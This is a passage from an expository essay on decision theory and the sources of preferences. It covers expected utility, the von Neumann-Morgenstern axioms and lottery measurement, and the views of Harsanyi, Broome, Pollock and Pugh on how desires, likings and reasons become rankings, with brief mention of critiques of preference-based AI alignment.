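# Human motivations as inputs to decision-theoretic accounts of value and ethics

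## What decision theory takes from a person

Decision theory studies how a person's choices should fit with what they believe and want. Its central rule for choices under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Economists use the same theory to describe and predict what people do. Some theories of ethics also rest on these utilities. The best known is the economist John Harsanyi's argument that the value of a state of affairs is a sum of individual utilities.

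The rule takes numbers as inputs, and these have to come from the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the theory is "a minimal account of rationality", which sets aside what it is appropriate to desire. Someone who prefers collecting string to having friends breaks no rule, as long as her other preferences are consistent with that one. The theory's conclusions therefore depend heavily on the preferences a person starts with, which matters most to anyone who hopes to draw an ethical verdict from them.

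### Desire, preference, welfare, utility

A motivation is any state that moves a person towards something or away from it, such as thirst, a liking for a tune, or a commitment to keep a promise. A desire is a favourable attitude towards one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire, but the most widely held view is that it is the disposition to act.

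A preference ranks one option above another. People seldom use the word for it. A waiter asks "Which would you like?", and as Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, points out, we often find out what people prefer by asking what they would choose, or like better, or think better. (Those three questions can get three different answers, which will matter later.)

Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that preferring A to B can't be defined as wanting A more. His example is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much soul-searching that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk to his health. Jack seeks medical help to stop, but he keeps smoking because he can seldom resist the urge. If "stronger" means more effective in producing action, his desire to smoke is stronger, and it may also be stronger in felt intensity. If "stronger"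 means the desire he would rather satisfy, his desire to quit is stronger. But that last sense already contains the notion of preference, so using it to define preference is circular. Harsanyi concludes that even a complete list of a person's desires leaves out her priorities, and that without priorities there is no utility function. One might dispute his verdict that Jack really prefers to quit, but "stronger" would still be ambiguous.

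Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Preferences can extend beyond one's own welfare. Someone may prefer that a stranger on the other side of the world recover from an illness, even if the recovery would not make her own life better.

The word "utility" has caused most of the confusion. In plain English it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, narrowed it to usefulness in producing benefit, pleasure or happiness. Broome (1999) recounts in *‘Utility’* that economists adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s but gradually came to use a person's "utility" to mean her own good. Decision theory has since added a technical meaning, in which utilities are numbers that a theorist assigns to outcomes so that the options with higher expected utility are exactly the ones the person prefers. On this definition, a banana has more utility because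 she prefers it, not the other way round.

### The four axioms

Only some sets of preferences allow such numbers, and in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which ones do. They considered preferences over prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability, like a lottery ticket. A certain outcome counts as a prospect in which that outcome has probability one. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the conditions as four axioms about judgements of what is better. The versions below are about preferences instead.

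*Completeness*: of any two prospects, the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. She never simply lacks a view.

*Transitivity* requires that if a person ranks one prospect at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.

*Independence* requires that if a person prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change her ranking. For example, someone who prefers a banana to a strawberry should also prefer a coin toss for a banana or a coconut to a coin toss for a strawberry or a coconut, because the chance of a coconut is the same in both.

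*Continuity* requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. It follows that no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people object that no probability of death would be worth accepting for ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a tiny risk of being run over.

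Decision theory also assumes that a person values a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as much as a single lottery with the same overall odds of each final prize.

### Measuring a strawberry

Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that utility could do more than rank outcomes. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking no better than 100, 0 and −8. But calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking. Suppose one coin toss yields outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another yields outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss has the higher expected utility. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second toss now averages 5 and has the higher expected utility. If only the order meant anything, the advice to maximise expected utility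 would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring utility through preferences between gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later published a simpler version of the method. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. We assign utility 0 to a coconut and 1 to a banana, then offer her a choice between a strawberry for sure and a lottery that gives her a banana with some probability and otherwise a coconut. She will take the lottery if the chance of a banana is very high, and the strawberry if it is very low. At some chance in between, she will not mind which she gets. If that chance is 60 per cent, the strawberry has utility 0.6.

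Balancing chances are connected to averages because the axioms allow us to replace each fruit with the lottery she regards as its equal. Suppose she is also indifferent between an apple and a 20 per cent chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut), so that an apple has utility 0.2. A coin toss between a strawberry, which has utility 0.6, and an apple is then equivalent to a two-stage gamble, with a 60 per cent chance of a banana on heads and a 20 per cent chance on tails. The overall chance of a banana is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the toss has utility 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the expected-utility formula comes from repeated substitution and the ordinary laws of probability.

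The scale also extends above 1 and below 0. If she likes grapes better than bananas, and is indifferent between a banana for sure and an 80 per cent chance of grapes (otherwise a coconut), then grapes have utility 1/0.8, or 1.25. A similar comparison gives a negative utility to any fruit she likes less than coconut.

The method is odd in that it assumes a person maximises expected utility in order to find out what her utilities are. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz answers that we are only running the rule backwards, and that every measurement of something we cannot observe directly relies on some assumption about how it shows up in things we can. The method can fail, though. Someone might prefer a banana to a strawberry and a strawberry to a coconut, yet refuse to trade the strawberry for any lottery between the other two, however good the odds. No odds would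 make her indifferent between the strawberry and the lottery, so the method cannot assign the strawberry a utility.

### Zero, unit and other people

We chose 0 for coconut and 1 for banana by convention, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales each have a conventional zero and unit. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68 Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit.

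We could multiply all the fruit utilities by 4 and add 1, making coconut 1, apple 1.8, strawberry 3.4 and banana 5. All preferences would stay the same, including those over lotteries. The strawberry had three times the utility of the apple on the old scale but has less than twice on the new one, so the ratio of their utilities is meaningless. Comparisons between gaps are meaningful because they don't change with the scale. The step from strawberry to banana is two-thirds of the step from coconut to strawberry on both scales (0.4 against 0.6, and 1.6 against 2.4). A utility scale of this kind contains no information beyond these comparisons between gaps.

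A person's utility function contains no information about how the strength of her preferences compares with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Both are indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Both can therefore be assigned utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. Yet one of them may have always dreamed of visiting Cardiff, while the other dislikes all three cities and merely dislikes Cardiff least. This could be true even if they agreed about every possible lottery, because each person's utilities are derived only from her own comparisons between her own options. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a common scale from another source.

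### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem also shows that preferences violating any of the axioms cannot be described this way.

The proof takes preferences as given. One person may rank strawberries above apples after years of careful tasting and another because of an advertisement seen last week, but if their rankings agree, so do their utilities. The theorem has no bearing on whether either would be better off with the strawberry.

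Even the claim that the numbers measure how much a person wants things needs a separate premise. Schwarz lists it in the argument for expected utility as the premise that the function in the theorem is the person's *true* utility function. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason one might doubt this. If we square the utility scale from the lotteries, the strawberry drops from 0.6 to 0.36, and we can describe the same person as maximising the expected *square root* of her utility on the new scale. This description is clumsier but still accurate, since she makes all the same choices. Arrow concluded that the original scale is convenient for describing behaviour under risk, but that the theorem gives it no special ethical significance.

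### Describing choice and saying what is good

People use utility descriptively, to represent what someone prefers, and evaluatively, to measure how good something is for her. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that economists, and lately many philosophers, have slipped from the descriptive use to the evaluative one because the same word covers both.

Suppose the goodness of a day for someone is just the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If her utility measures her good, then one hour for certain is as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and none. Broome calls the general assumption that utility measures good Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He finds it implausible on its face, since the risk itself may well be bad for her. She can also dislike the risk without breaking any axiom. Let her utility be the square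 root of her hours. The certain hour then has utility 1 and the toss about 0.71, so she maximises expected utility by taking the certain hour, even though her utility doesn't measure her welfare.

Harsanyi, by contrast, thought that these utilities show how much subjective importance a person attaches to her various needs and interests, and therefore have a legitimate place in ethics. Broome replies that this argument depends on what Harsanyi took the word "utility" to mean. Broome seems right on that narrow point, because none of the four axioms refers to importance or good.

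A better defence of the evaluative use, which Broome himself has explored, is that welfare may have no natural units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow an analogy from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" might mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, until someone settles which. If welfare is like that, we may be free to use lotteries to settle what "twice as much" welfare means. But we could also count how many years in poor health a person would regard as equal to one year in good health, count the smallest steps of pleasure she can notice, or identify pleasure with some physical quantity such as the firing rate of neurons. Each of these measures makes its own assumption. The last, for instance, assumes that the same firing rate contributes equally to someone's welfare in every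 situation. So we can use the lottery scale to measure welfare, but only if we have argued for it or chosen it.

### Four places to start

Decision theory takes a person's preferences as given, but in practice someone has to find them. A theorist can start with motivations, asking which drives, desires and likings move a person and how they combine into a ranking. She can infer a *revealed preference* from what the person chooses when other things are available (some economists hold that a preference is nothing more than such a pattern of choice). She can ask the person, usually in a survey, and get a *stated preference*. Or she can look in the brain for a *neural value signal*, activity that rises and falls with how much an option is worth to the chooser, as measured by choices or ratings.

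The four don't always agree, so the choice among them is more than a matter of convenience. Ethics presents a further difficulty because people choose partly out of concern for others, or for justice, or from loyalty to a tradition. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

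Suppose a new tax prices Jack the smoker out of cigarettes. Judging by his past purchases, he has lost something he preferred to the other uses of his money. Judging by what he says, the tax has given him the help quitting that he was asking his doctor for. His cravings count against the tax, at least for a while. A neuroscientist might find that the sight of a packet still sets off a strong response in his brain, and would then have to decide whether that response is evidence of what is good for him or only of his habit. Decision theory can turn any of these rankings into utilities, provided the ranking obeys the axioms, so whether the tax helped or harmed Jack will depend on which ranking is used.

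## How drives, desires and likings become preferences

If we start with Jack's motivations, we need to explain how his craving for cigarettes and fear of illness turn into a preference between smoking and quitting. Harsanyi's explanation depends on how much thought goes into a preference. He calls a preference *unreasoned* if the person forms it with little or no deliberation, and *reasoned* if she thinks it through.

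### Habit and deliberation

Unreasoned preferences come from drives, some inborn and some acquired. We acquire drives through what psychologists call the Law of Effect. When an action has satisfying results, our drive to repeat it in similar situations strengthens, and when the results frustrate us, that drive weakens. Most of this happens without our noticing.

Harsanyi's example is a man who drinks coffee every morning because he has enjoyed it for years. He has good reason to carry on, but he has never compared coffee with most other drinks or looked into their costs and effects on health, so his habit doesn't show that coffee is the best morning drink for him. This probably doesn't matter much, because a better drink would improve his life only slightly and the habit saves him from thinking about it every morning.

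The same kind of learning can mislead us, because we tend to carry a response over to situations that only resemble the original one. Someone may dislike a stranger because his accent reminds them of a bad teacher from years ago, and never realise why.

Reasoned preferences rest on factual assumptions. Suppose someone prefers concert A to concert B because she expects better music, thinks it will improve her musical education, and hopes to see her friends there. Harsanyi calls an attribute intrinsically desirable if it makes something worth pursuing as an end, and instrumentally desirable if it makes something useful for another end. How much she cares about each attribute depends on her temperament, her experiences and the people around her. Whether the concerts have these attributes is a question of fact, and she may be wrong. If she learns that her friends have tickets for B, her preference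 may change even though she cares about music and friends as much as before. Even with all the facts, she has to decide which set of reasons matters more, and Harsanyi offers no rule for doing that.

He presents this as a modification of the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that our ends come from our passions and that reason only finds the means. Harsanyi agrees that reason alone cannot motivate anyone, but he thinks it can suggest ends as well as means, by showing us that something has attributes we find desirable for their own sake. For example, someone who has never heard a string quartet can hardly want to hear one for its own sake until she learns what it is like. This departs from Hume less than it seems to, because Harsanyi still thinks that, given the facts, our drives determine what we prefer, and Hume himself allowed that we lose a passion when we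 discover that it rests on a false belief.

Means can also turn into ends, a process Harsanyi calls transmutation. An engineering student takes up mathematics because he needs it for calculations, then finds that he enjoys it for itself. A lonely man who wants friends to make his life better deliberately tries to care about them for their own sake, since he won't have real friendships otherwise. But people can also come to treat making money or keeping fit as the centre of their lives, at the expense of things they would care about more if they were better informed. The student's love of mathematics and an obsession with money can arise in the same way, so we can't tell from a desire's origin whether it deserves the importance we give it.

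### From desires to a ranking

As Jack's case showed, we can't infer a person's ranking from the strength of his desires, and this is true of people who aren't addicts too. Harsanyi defines desiring something as preferring to have it rather than not have it. If a woman desires both a successful career and time with her children, we know she would rather have each than go without it, but not how many evenings at home she would give up for a promotion. Harsanyi thinks people have much the same basic desires, such as those for health, friendship, knowledge and control over their own lives, but differ in how they rank these things and how they prefer to satisfy them. He complains that philosophers such as Derek Parfit and James Griffin write of "desire" theories when only preferences could supply the utilities.

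One might reply that desires differ in strength. If the woman's desire for the promotion has strength 7 and her desire for the evenings has strength 9, her ranking follows by arithmetic. Harsanyi answers that this just builds her preferences into her desires. His answer is fair if we got the strengths from her preferences, as in the lottery method, but less fair if her desires have those strengths first and she works out her preferences from them.

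### How a mind could store its values

The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that human minds and artificial agents would both have to work in roughly this second way, because neither has room to store a ranking.

Suppose 30 features of a situation, such as having ice cream or being in pain, matter to someone, and each can be present or absent. That gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and a complete ranking needs a place for each. Pollock cites an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that human memory holds about a billion bits. Storing an arbitrary ranking of a billion items would take about 30 billion bits. Pollock thinks at least 150 features matter to a real person, which gives at least 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵.

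(His own figures appear to be 2⁶⁰ and 2³⁰⁰, perhaps because he counts the presence and the absence of a feature separately. With 30 features, the correction makes a large difference, since the ranking is now only about thirty times too big for Landauer's estimate. With 150, it is still impossibly large.)

Pollock's alternative is to store a number for each feature and add them up. Suppose a woman values ice cream at 5, sitting on a sunny terrace at 3, and eating a dill pickle at −1. She can work out that ice cream on the terrace is worth 8 without storing a value for the combination.

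A friend offers her the ice cream if she eats the pickle first. Adding their separate values gives 4, but the pickle spoils the ice cream, so the two together are worth −2 to her. She needs a separate entry for this pair, which overrides the entries for its parts. A pickle followed by ice cream on the terrace is then worth −2 + 3 = 1.

Entries can also overlap. Suppose she has stored a value of 9 for ice cream with chocolate sauce. To evaluate a pickle followed by ice cream with sauce, she adds the entries for pickle and ice cream (−2) and ice cream with sauce (9), then subtracts the entry for ice cream (5), which she would otherwise count twice. The total is 2. With this method, 150 features require only 150 entries, plus one for each exception.

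The method saves space only if exceptions are rare. If most things interacted as badly as pickles and ice cream, the list of exceptions would become as unmanageable as the ranking. Pollock defends the assumption that exceptions are rare by appealing to causal reasoning in general, in which we expect a cause to have its usual effect unless we know of something that interferes.

### Could a rule do without the numbers?

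Pollock argues that we can't compress a ranking in the same way, because we can't add ranks together. Knowing that ice cream comes fourth and sunshine ninth doesn't tell us where the two together would rank.

But a mind can generate a ranking from a short rule instead of storing it item by item. For example, someone could list her 150 features in order of importance and compare any two situations by the most important feature on which they differ, just as we alphabetize words by the first letter on which they differ. Her list would rank all 10⁴⁵ combinations without containing any numbers.

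Other rules are more flexible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy human preferences. They agree with Pollock that a list of comparisons would waste a lot of space, but they mention several compact alternatives to a single scale of utility. One is a conditional preference network, which records preferences that depend on circumstances. It can handle Pollock's example without arithmetic, using an entry such as "Other things being equal, ice cream rather than none, unless I have just eaten a pickle".

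So the storage argument rules out a memorised list, but it doesn't show that we store numbers. *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015) likewise argues that computational efficiency can't settle whether desires or preferences are more basic. It leans towards preferences because they make some things easier to explain.

Still, these rules have drawbacks. The alphabetical rule never lets several smaller goods outweigh a larger one. If ice cream ranks above sunshine and good company, a person following the rule will take the ice cream over both together. The rule also violates continuity when extended to gambles, because she would not accept even a tiny risk to the top feature for the sake of features lower down. A conditional network may leave many pairs unranked. For instance, we can't tell from the entry about the pickle whether she would give up ice cream for sunshine. Numbers are therefore most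 useful when a person has to trade off many things or weigh them by how likely they are.

Pollock has another argument for them, which seems stronger than the one about storage. We can tell whether we like one thing a lot better than another or only a little better. We couldn't make that distinction if we had only a ranking.

He grants that nobody can look inward and read off a number, but he suggests that we estimate the value of a plan quickly and imprecisely, as we do lengths and areas. We can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either. We can also sketch a shape whose area is roughly the average of the areas of three irregular shapes, although calculating it would be very hard.

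On this view, preferences between lotteries might serve as a measure of values. But we can use them this way only if we already have some reason to think the measure stays constant, and that reason can't come from another measure of the same kind. If Pollock is right, the values exist before the lottery method measures them, so we can ask whether it measures them accurately. Broome's point about risk gives a reason to doubt that it does, because a person's choices between lotteries may also reflect a dislike of risk itself.

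### What desires answer to

Pollock denies that any numbers we store come from our desires, because we correct our desires by appealing to something else.

Pollock imagines a woman who longs to travel abroad because she expects to enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened to be surrounded by people speaking a language she doesn't know. Her desire to travel disappears, and we would think her irrational if it didn't. She had forgotten to consider the flights, and she had considered the food but wrongly expected to like it. Pollock concludes that we should correct our desires to fit our likings.

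A general liking can be mistaken too. Suppose instead that she travels for years and always tells people that she really likes it, but she never enjoys a trip and hasn't noticed this. She has what Pollock calls a *feature-liking*, a favourable attitude towards a kind of situation, and she should give it up when she notices how she feels on her trips. That feeling is more basic, and Pollock calls it *situation-liking*, meaning how much a person likes the situation she is in at the time. It needn't be about anything in particular. Someone having a tooth filled may like her situation less than she will tomorrow, even if she believes the same things about her life on both days.

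Wanting something is different from expecting to like it, and neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between wanting and liking. Pollock reports that he knows he always enjoys skiing, yet this doesn't make him want to go. Conversely, the smell of garlic can give someone an overwhelming desire for a dish that she knows will disappoint her and upset her stomach. Pollock regards both cases as failures of rationality, because a desire ought to follow what we know about our likings.

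Feelings last for different lengths of time, so Pollock treats situation-liking as a rate at which value accumulates. If L(t) is how much a person likes her situation at time t, the value of a course of action is

V = ∫ L(t) dt,

taken from the moment she acts until the end of her life. Suppose an hour at the dentist lowers her liking by 6, and being free of toothache then raises it by 0.5 for a hundred hours. The visit changes the total by −6 + 50 = 44. If the treatment works only half the time, the expected change is −6 + 25 = 19. The entry for ice cream in her memory should be the total change in liking that she can expect ice cream to cause.

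Pollock thinks that we have to learn most of these entries. Nobody could be born valuing democracy, because she would have to be born with the concept of democracy, which takes considerable knowledge of the world. Hunger, thirst and pain, by contrast, can affect how much an infant likes its situation before it has any concepts. Through conditioning, beliefs later come to affect liking too. A very long chain of associations is supposed to lead from bodily comfort to an attachment to democracy. Pollock calls this mechanism crude and leaves open whether it could produce our more complicated social motives. He allows that some responses, such as those to property and revenge, may be inborn.

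### Does value come down to pleasure?

Pollock notes that his theory closely resembles Bentham's, which holds that only happiness is good in itself. In partial defence, he says he aims to explain how people evaluate things and leaves aside whether liking is what makes them valuable, though he has some sympathy with that idea.

Pollock also corrects likings that rest on false beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make the world seem any way we chose. A physicist who cannot construct a unified theory of physics could enter the machine and live contentedly, believing he had done it. Pollock denies that this gives the physicist a reason to enter, because the relevant measure is how much he would like his situation if he knew the truth about it.

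But if value comes from a feeling, why should the truth matter when the feeling is the same without it? Pollock explains that he wants to really construct the theory, not just think he has. This desire is about the world outside his mind, and Harsanyi's case against hedonism relies on desires of this kind.

According to Harsanyi, fans feel pleased when their team wins only because they already wanted it to win. Likewise, people often eat because they are hungry, or look something up because they are curious, without thinking about the pleasure of doing so or the discomfort of going without. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may be happy to do so, but their main aim is the children's happiness.

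Pollock could answer that the fan's desire grew out of earlier pleasures, perhaps afternoons at the ground with her father. Harsanyi's account of how satisfaction strengthens our drives allows for this. But it doesn't follow that she now wants her team to win *for the sake of* pleasure, any more than the engineering student still studies mathematics for the sake of engineering.

The formula for V also has trouble with benefits that come after the agent's death. Suppose a mother with one hour to live signs papers that will support her children for twenty years. On Pollock's account, signing can add value only by affecting how much she likes her situation, or would like it if fully informed, during that hour. If she had signed ten years earlier, and it had pleased her equally throughout, the same support would have been worth almost 90,000 times as much. She would surely find this absurd, since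 she cares about the twenty years of support. Her case backs Hitchcock's objection, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, that Pollock's wider model is egoistic, though Hitchcock thinks it improves on models built from beliefs and desires.

Harsanyi also retells a story in which Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his painful last illness, saying, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly." If situation-liking is a feeling, Freud presumably felt worse without the drugs, and Pollock would have to call his choice irrational. Pollock might reply that situation-liking combines every kind of positive feeling, and that Freud liked being lucid better on the whole. But if our only evidence for this is that Freud refused the drugs, "liking" just means preference and cannot explain where preferences come from.

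Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument. Liking is still a good test of many everyday desires, including the traveller's, since she wanted to go abroad to enjoy herself.

### Built-in values and learned ones

George Pugh's *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (1979) presents a similar view, which he reached through engineering. He ran a company that designed automated decision systems, and he came to think that evolution had designed the brain on the same principle.

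A simple control system classifies its situation and looks up the matching response in a table. In a complicated environment, the table becomes far too long, much as Pollock's ranking does. A more flexible system uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of several possible actions, scores those outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome scores highest. The designer has to supply the scoring rule, because the system has no other basis for judging outcomes.

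Pugh thinks natural selection gave us our scoring rule in the form of sensations such as pain, hunger, joy, sorrow, pride and shame. He calls these *primary values*. We experience them as part of the world, much as we see colours as belonging to objects. So when we imagine the outcome of an action, it already seems painful or shameful, and we don't need a separate step to score it.

Nobody has time to trace every choice through to the joys and sorrows it will eventually bring, so we learn *secondary values*, including habits, rules of thumb and ethical principles. Pugh compares them to the values that players assign to chess pieces. A queen matters only as a way of achieving or preventing checkmate, but by counting it as nine pawns, a player can judge an exchange without working out the rest of the game. "Don't lie" would similarly sum up what tends to happen to people who lie. On this view,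 a person's ultimate test of the principle is whether following it leads to outcomes that are good by her primary values.

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this left out culture. Pugh replied that people adopt their society's values as secondary values, largely because they want others to admire them. He thinks traditional moral values mostly concern how we would like *other people* to behave. Gossip spreads these standards, and pride and shame give each of us a motive to meet them. He also uses this to explain the conflict between what we want to do and what we think we ought to do. Our wish for food or rest competes with our wish for respect, which usually takes longer to satisfy. His account is more social than Pollock's, although people who want respect still want it for themselves.

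The comparison with chess is less convincing for ethical principles than for rules of thumb. A good player will happily give up her queen to force checkmate. If honesty were like a queen, an honest person would happily lie whenever she was sure that the lie would save her some pain without causing her shame or harming her reputation. Some people are like that, but we wouldn't usually say they value honesty. Pugh might answer that a liar can feel ashamed even if nobody catches her. But then she is ashamed of the lie itself, which suggests that honesty matters to her for its own sake.

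A footnote of Pugh's suggests a better description. He observes that many chess programs chose moves solely by the values of the pieces, and that for such a program these are the primary values. Someone brought up to be honest may be in the same position. Honesty may have begun as a useful shortcut for her parents, but for her it is an end, as mathematics became for Harsanyi's student.

### Does an evolved motive carry authority?

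Pugh thinks that asking whether we *ought* to decide by our inborn standards is like asking whether the sun ought to set in the evening. In his view we have no choice, because we are built to decide that way.

If he is right, there would be no point in telling people to abandon all their inborn standards at once. But we usually want to know whether to act on one particular motive, and we can criticise that motive by appeal to our other motives. Someone can be ashamed of her envy, for instance, and try to overcome it. Even if her shame and envy are both inborn, she still has to decide which to follow.

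Asking what a motive evolved for doesn't help either. Pugh describes a little girl who wants to protect a puppy because its "cute" features trigger a response that evolved for the care of babies. She knows it isn't a baby. Learning where her tenderness came from gives her no reason either to stop caring for the puppy or to continue.

The comparison with automated systems fails here. Such a system shouldn't change its scoring rule, because an engineer chose the rule to serve the engineer's own aims. Natural selection has no aims, and it favoured our feelings for their effects on reproduction in small communities. Pugh himself thinks our social feelings work less well in large cities, where people deal mostly with strangers and reputation matters less. Inborn feelings will move us whatever we think of them, and they are good evidence of what we will find satisfying, but their origin doesn't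 settle whether we should act on them.

### Preferences built from reasons

Unlike Pollock and Pugh, who both look for feelings underlying our preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for reasons. They call preference a *thin* concept because it ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason why. *Thick* concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, both describe and evaluate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose a friend asks what you think of his terrible novel. You first evaluate each possible answer under separate concepts, such as how honest it would be and how kind. You then commensurate these verdicts, weighing them against each other to rank the answers as far as you can. Finally, you decide on an answer in light of the ranking. They don't claim that people go through all three steps every time,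 since habit can store the results of earlier evaluations.

Harsanyi's example of the two concerts already contained much of this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that many values are too complicated to treat as simple features of a situation. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything its field already knew, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Pollock could still store a number for "helpful", but most of the effort would go into deciding when the word applies, which his arithmetic doesn't cover.

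*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that rankings leave out people's reasons. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Another person might look after her health so that she can be there for her children. Her reason suggests that her priorities might change once they have grown up, which we couldn't guess from her ranking alone.

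Edelman and colleagues therefore recommend what they call thick models of value, which record people's reasons and limit what can count as a value. One such limit would admit only things that are part of living well and exclude mere means, such as acquiring wealth. This seems to conflict with Harsanyi's approach. Harsanyi would ask what a man who loves money for its own sake would prefer if he had all the relevant information, whereas a model with this limit would exclude wealth regardless of what the man would prefer.

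Edelman and colleagues also suggest accepting a new value if it improves on the old ones. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect for the person she is talking to, and this could help her judge when each should come first. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

It is also unclear whether reasons are more basic than desires. The philosopher Tim Scanlon holds that we desire things like friendship because we understand that they are good for us. In reply, Harsanyi thinks that they are good for us because we desire them. Solitary creatures who had no desire for company and couldn't enjoy it might understand that allies are useful, but friendship would have no value for them in itself. If Harsanyi is right, friendship gives us reasons only because we have certain desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can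 accept this, since they count desires among our reasons.

Reasons, however, leave the same gap that Harsanyi found in desires. A complete list of someone's reasons for going to each concert doesn't include her priorities, just as a complete list of Jack's desires doesn't include his. She arrives at a ranking only by weighing the reasons against each other, and calling this step "commensuration" doesn't explain how she does it.

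Sometimes a person can't turn her drives, desires and likings into a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might understand the reasons for each option and still prefer neither. She needn't be indifferent either. If she were, a slightly better flat in the new country should make her go, but it may well not. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

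## Why the rules of consistency depend on motives

Someone who can't decide between staying in poverty and emigrating has a gap in her preferences, which utilities can't represent. Utilities also can't represent preferences that contradict each other, as some people's seem to. But we can't tell whether two preferences conflict until we know exactly which options they compare, and for that we may need to know the person's motives.

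### Maurice's holiday

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, imagines a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He seems to violate transitivity, which, given the first two preferences, requires him to prefer home to mountaineering. We can't assign utilities to the three options, because home would need both a higher and a lower number than mountaineering.

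Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, but not if he turned down Rome. So "home" covers two outcomes that he cares about differently. His full ranking, from best to worst, is home after turning down Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home after turning down the mountains. This ranking is no longer circular, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it.

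Philosophers call this redescription a finer *individuation* of outcomes, meaning that Maurice counts as two outcomes what an observer had counted as one.

### The mother's coin

A mother has one sweet that she can't divide, and her two children, Ann and Ben, both want it. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. The economist Mark Machina published a version of this example in 1989, and Peter Diamond had earlier used a similar one against Harsanyi.

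Her preference seems to break the independence axiom, and also a close relative of it called the *sure-thing principle*, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain. If two options have the same outcome when a coin lands heads, we can replace that shared outcome with any other shared outcome, and her preference between the options should stay the same. Here is who gets the sweet under each option:

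| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann | Ben |
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Give it to Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Toss with the sides swapped | Ben | Ann |

The mother prefers tossing the coin to giving the sweet to Ann. Ann gets it on heads under both options. If Ben gets it on heads instead, the toss becomes giving it to Ben, and giving it to Ann becomes a swapped toss, where Ben gets it on heads and Ann on tails. So the principle requires her to prefer giving it to Ben over the swapped toss, but she prefers the swapped toss. Utilities don't explain her preference for tossing either. If each child's having the sweet has utility 0.5, a toss also averages 0.5, so she has no reason to toss the coin.

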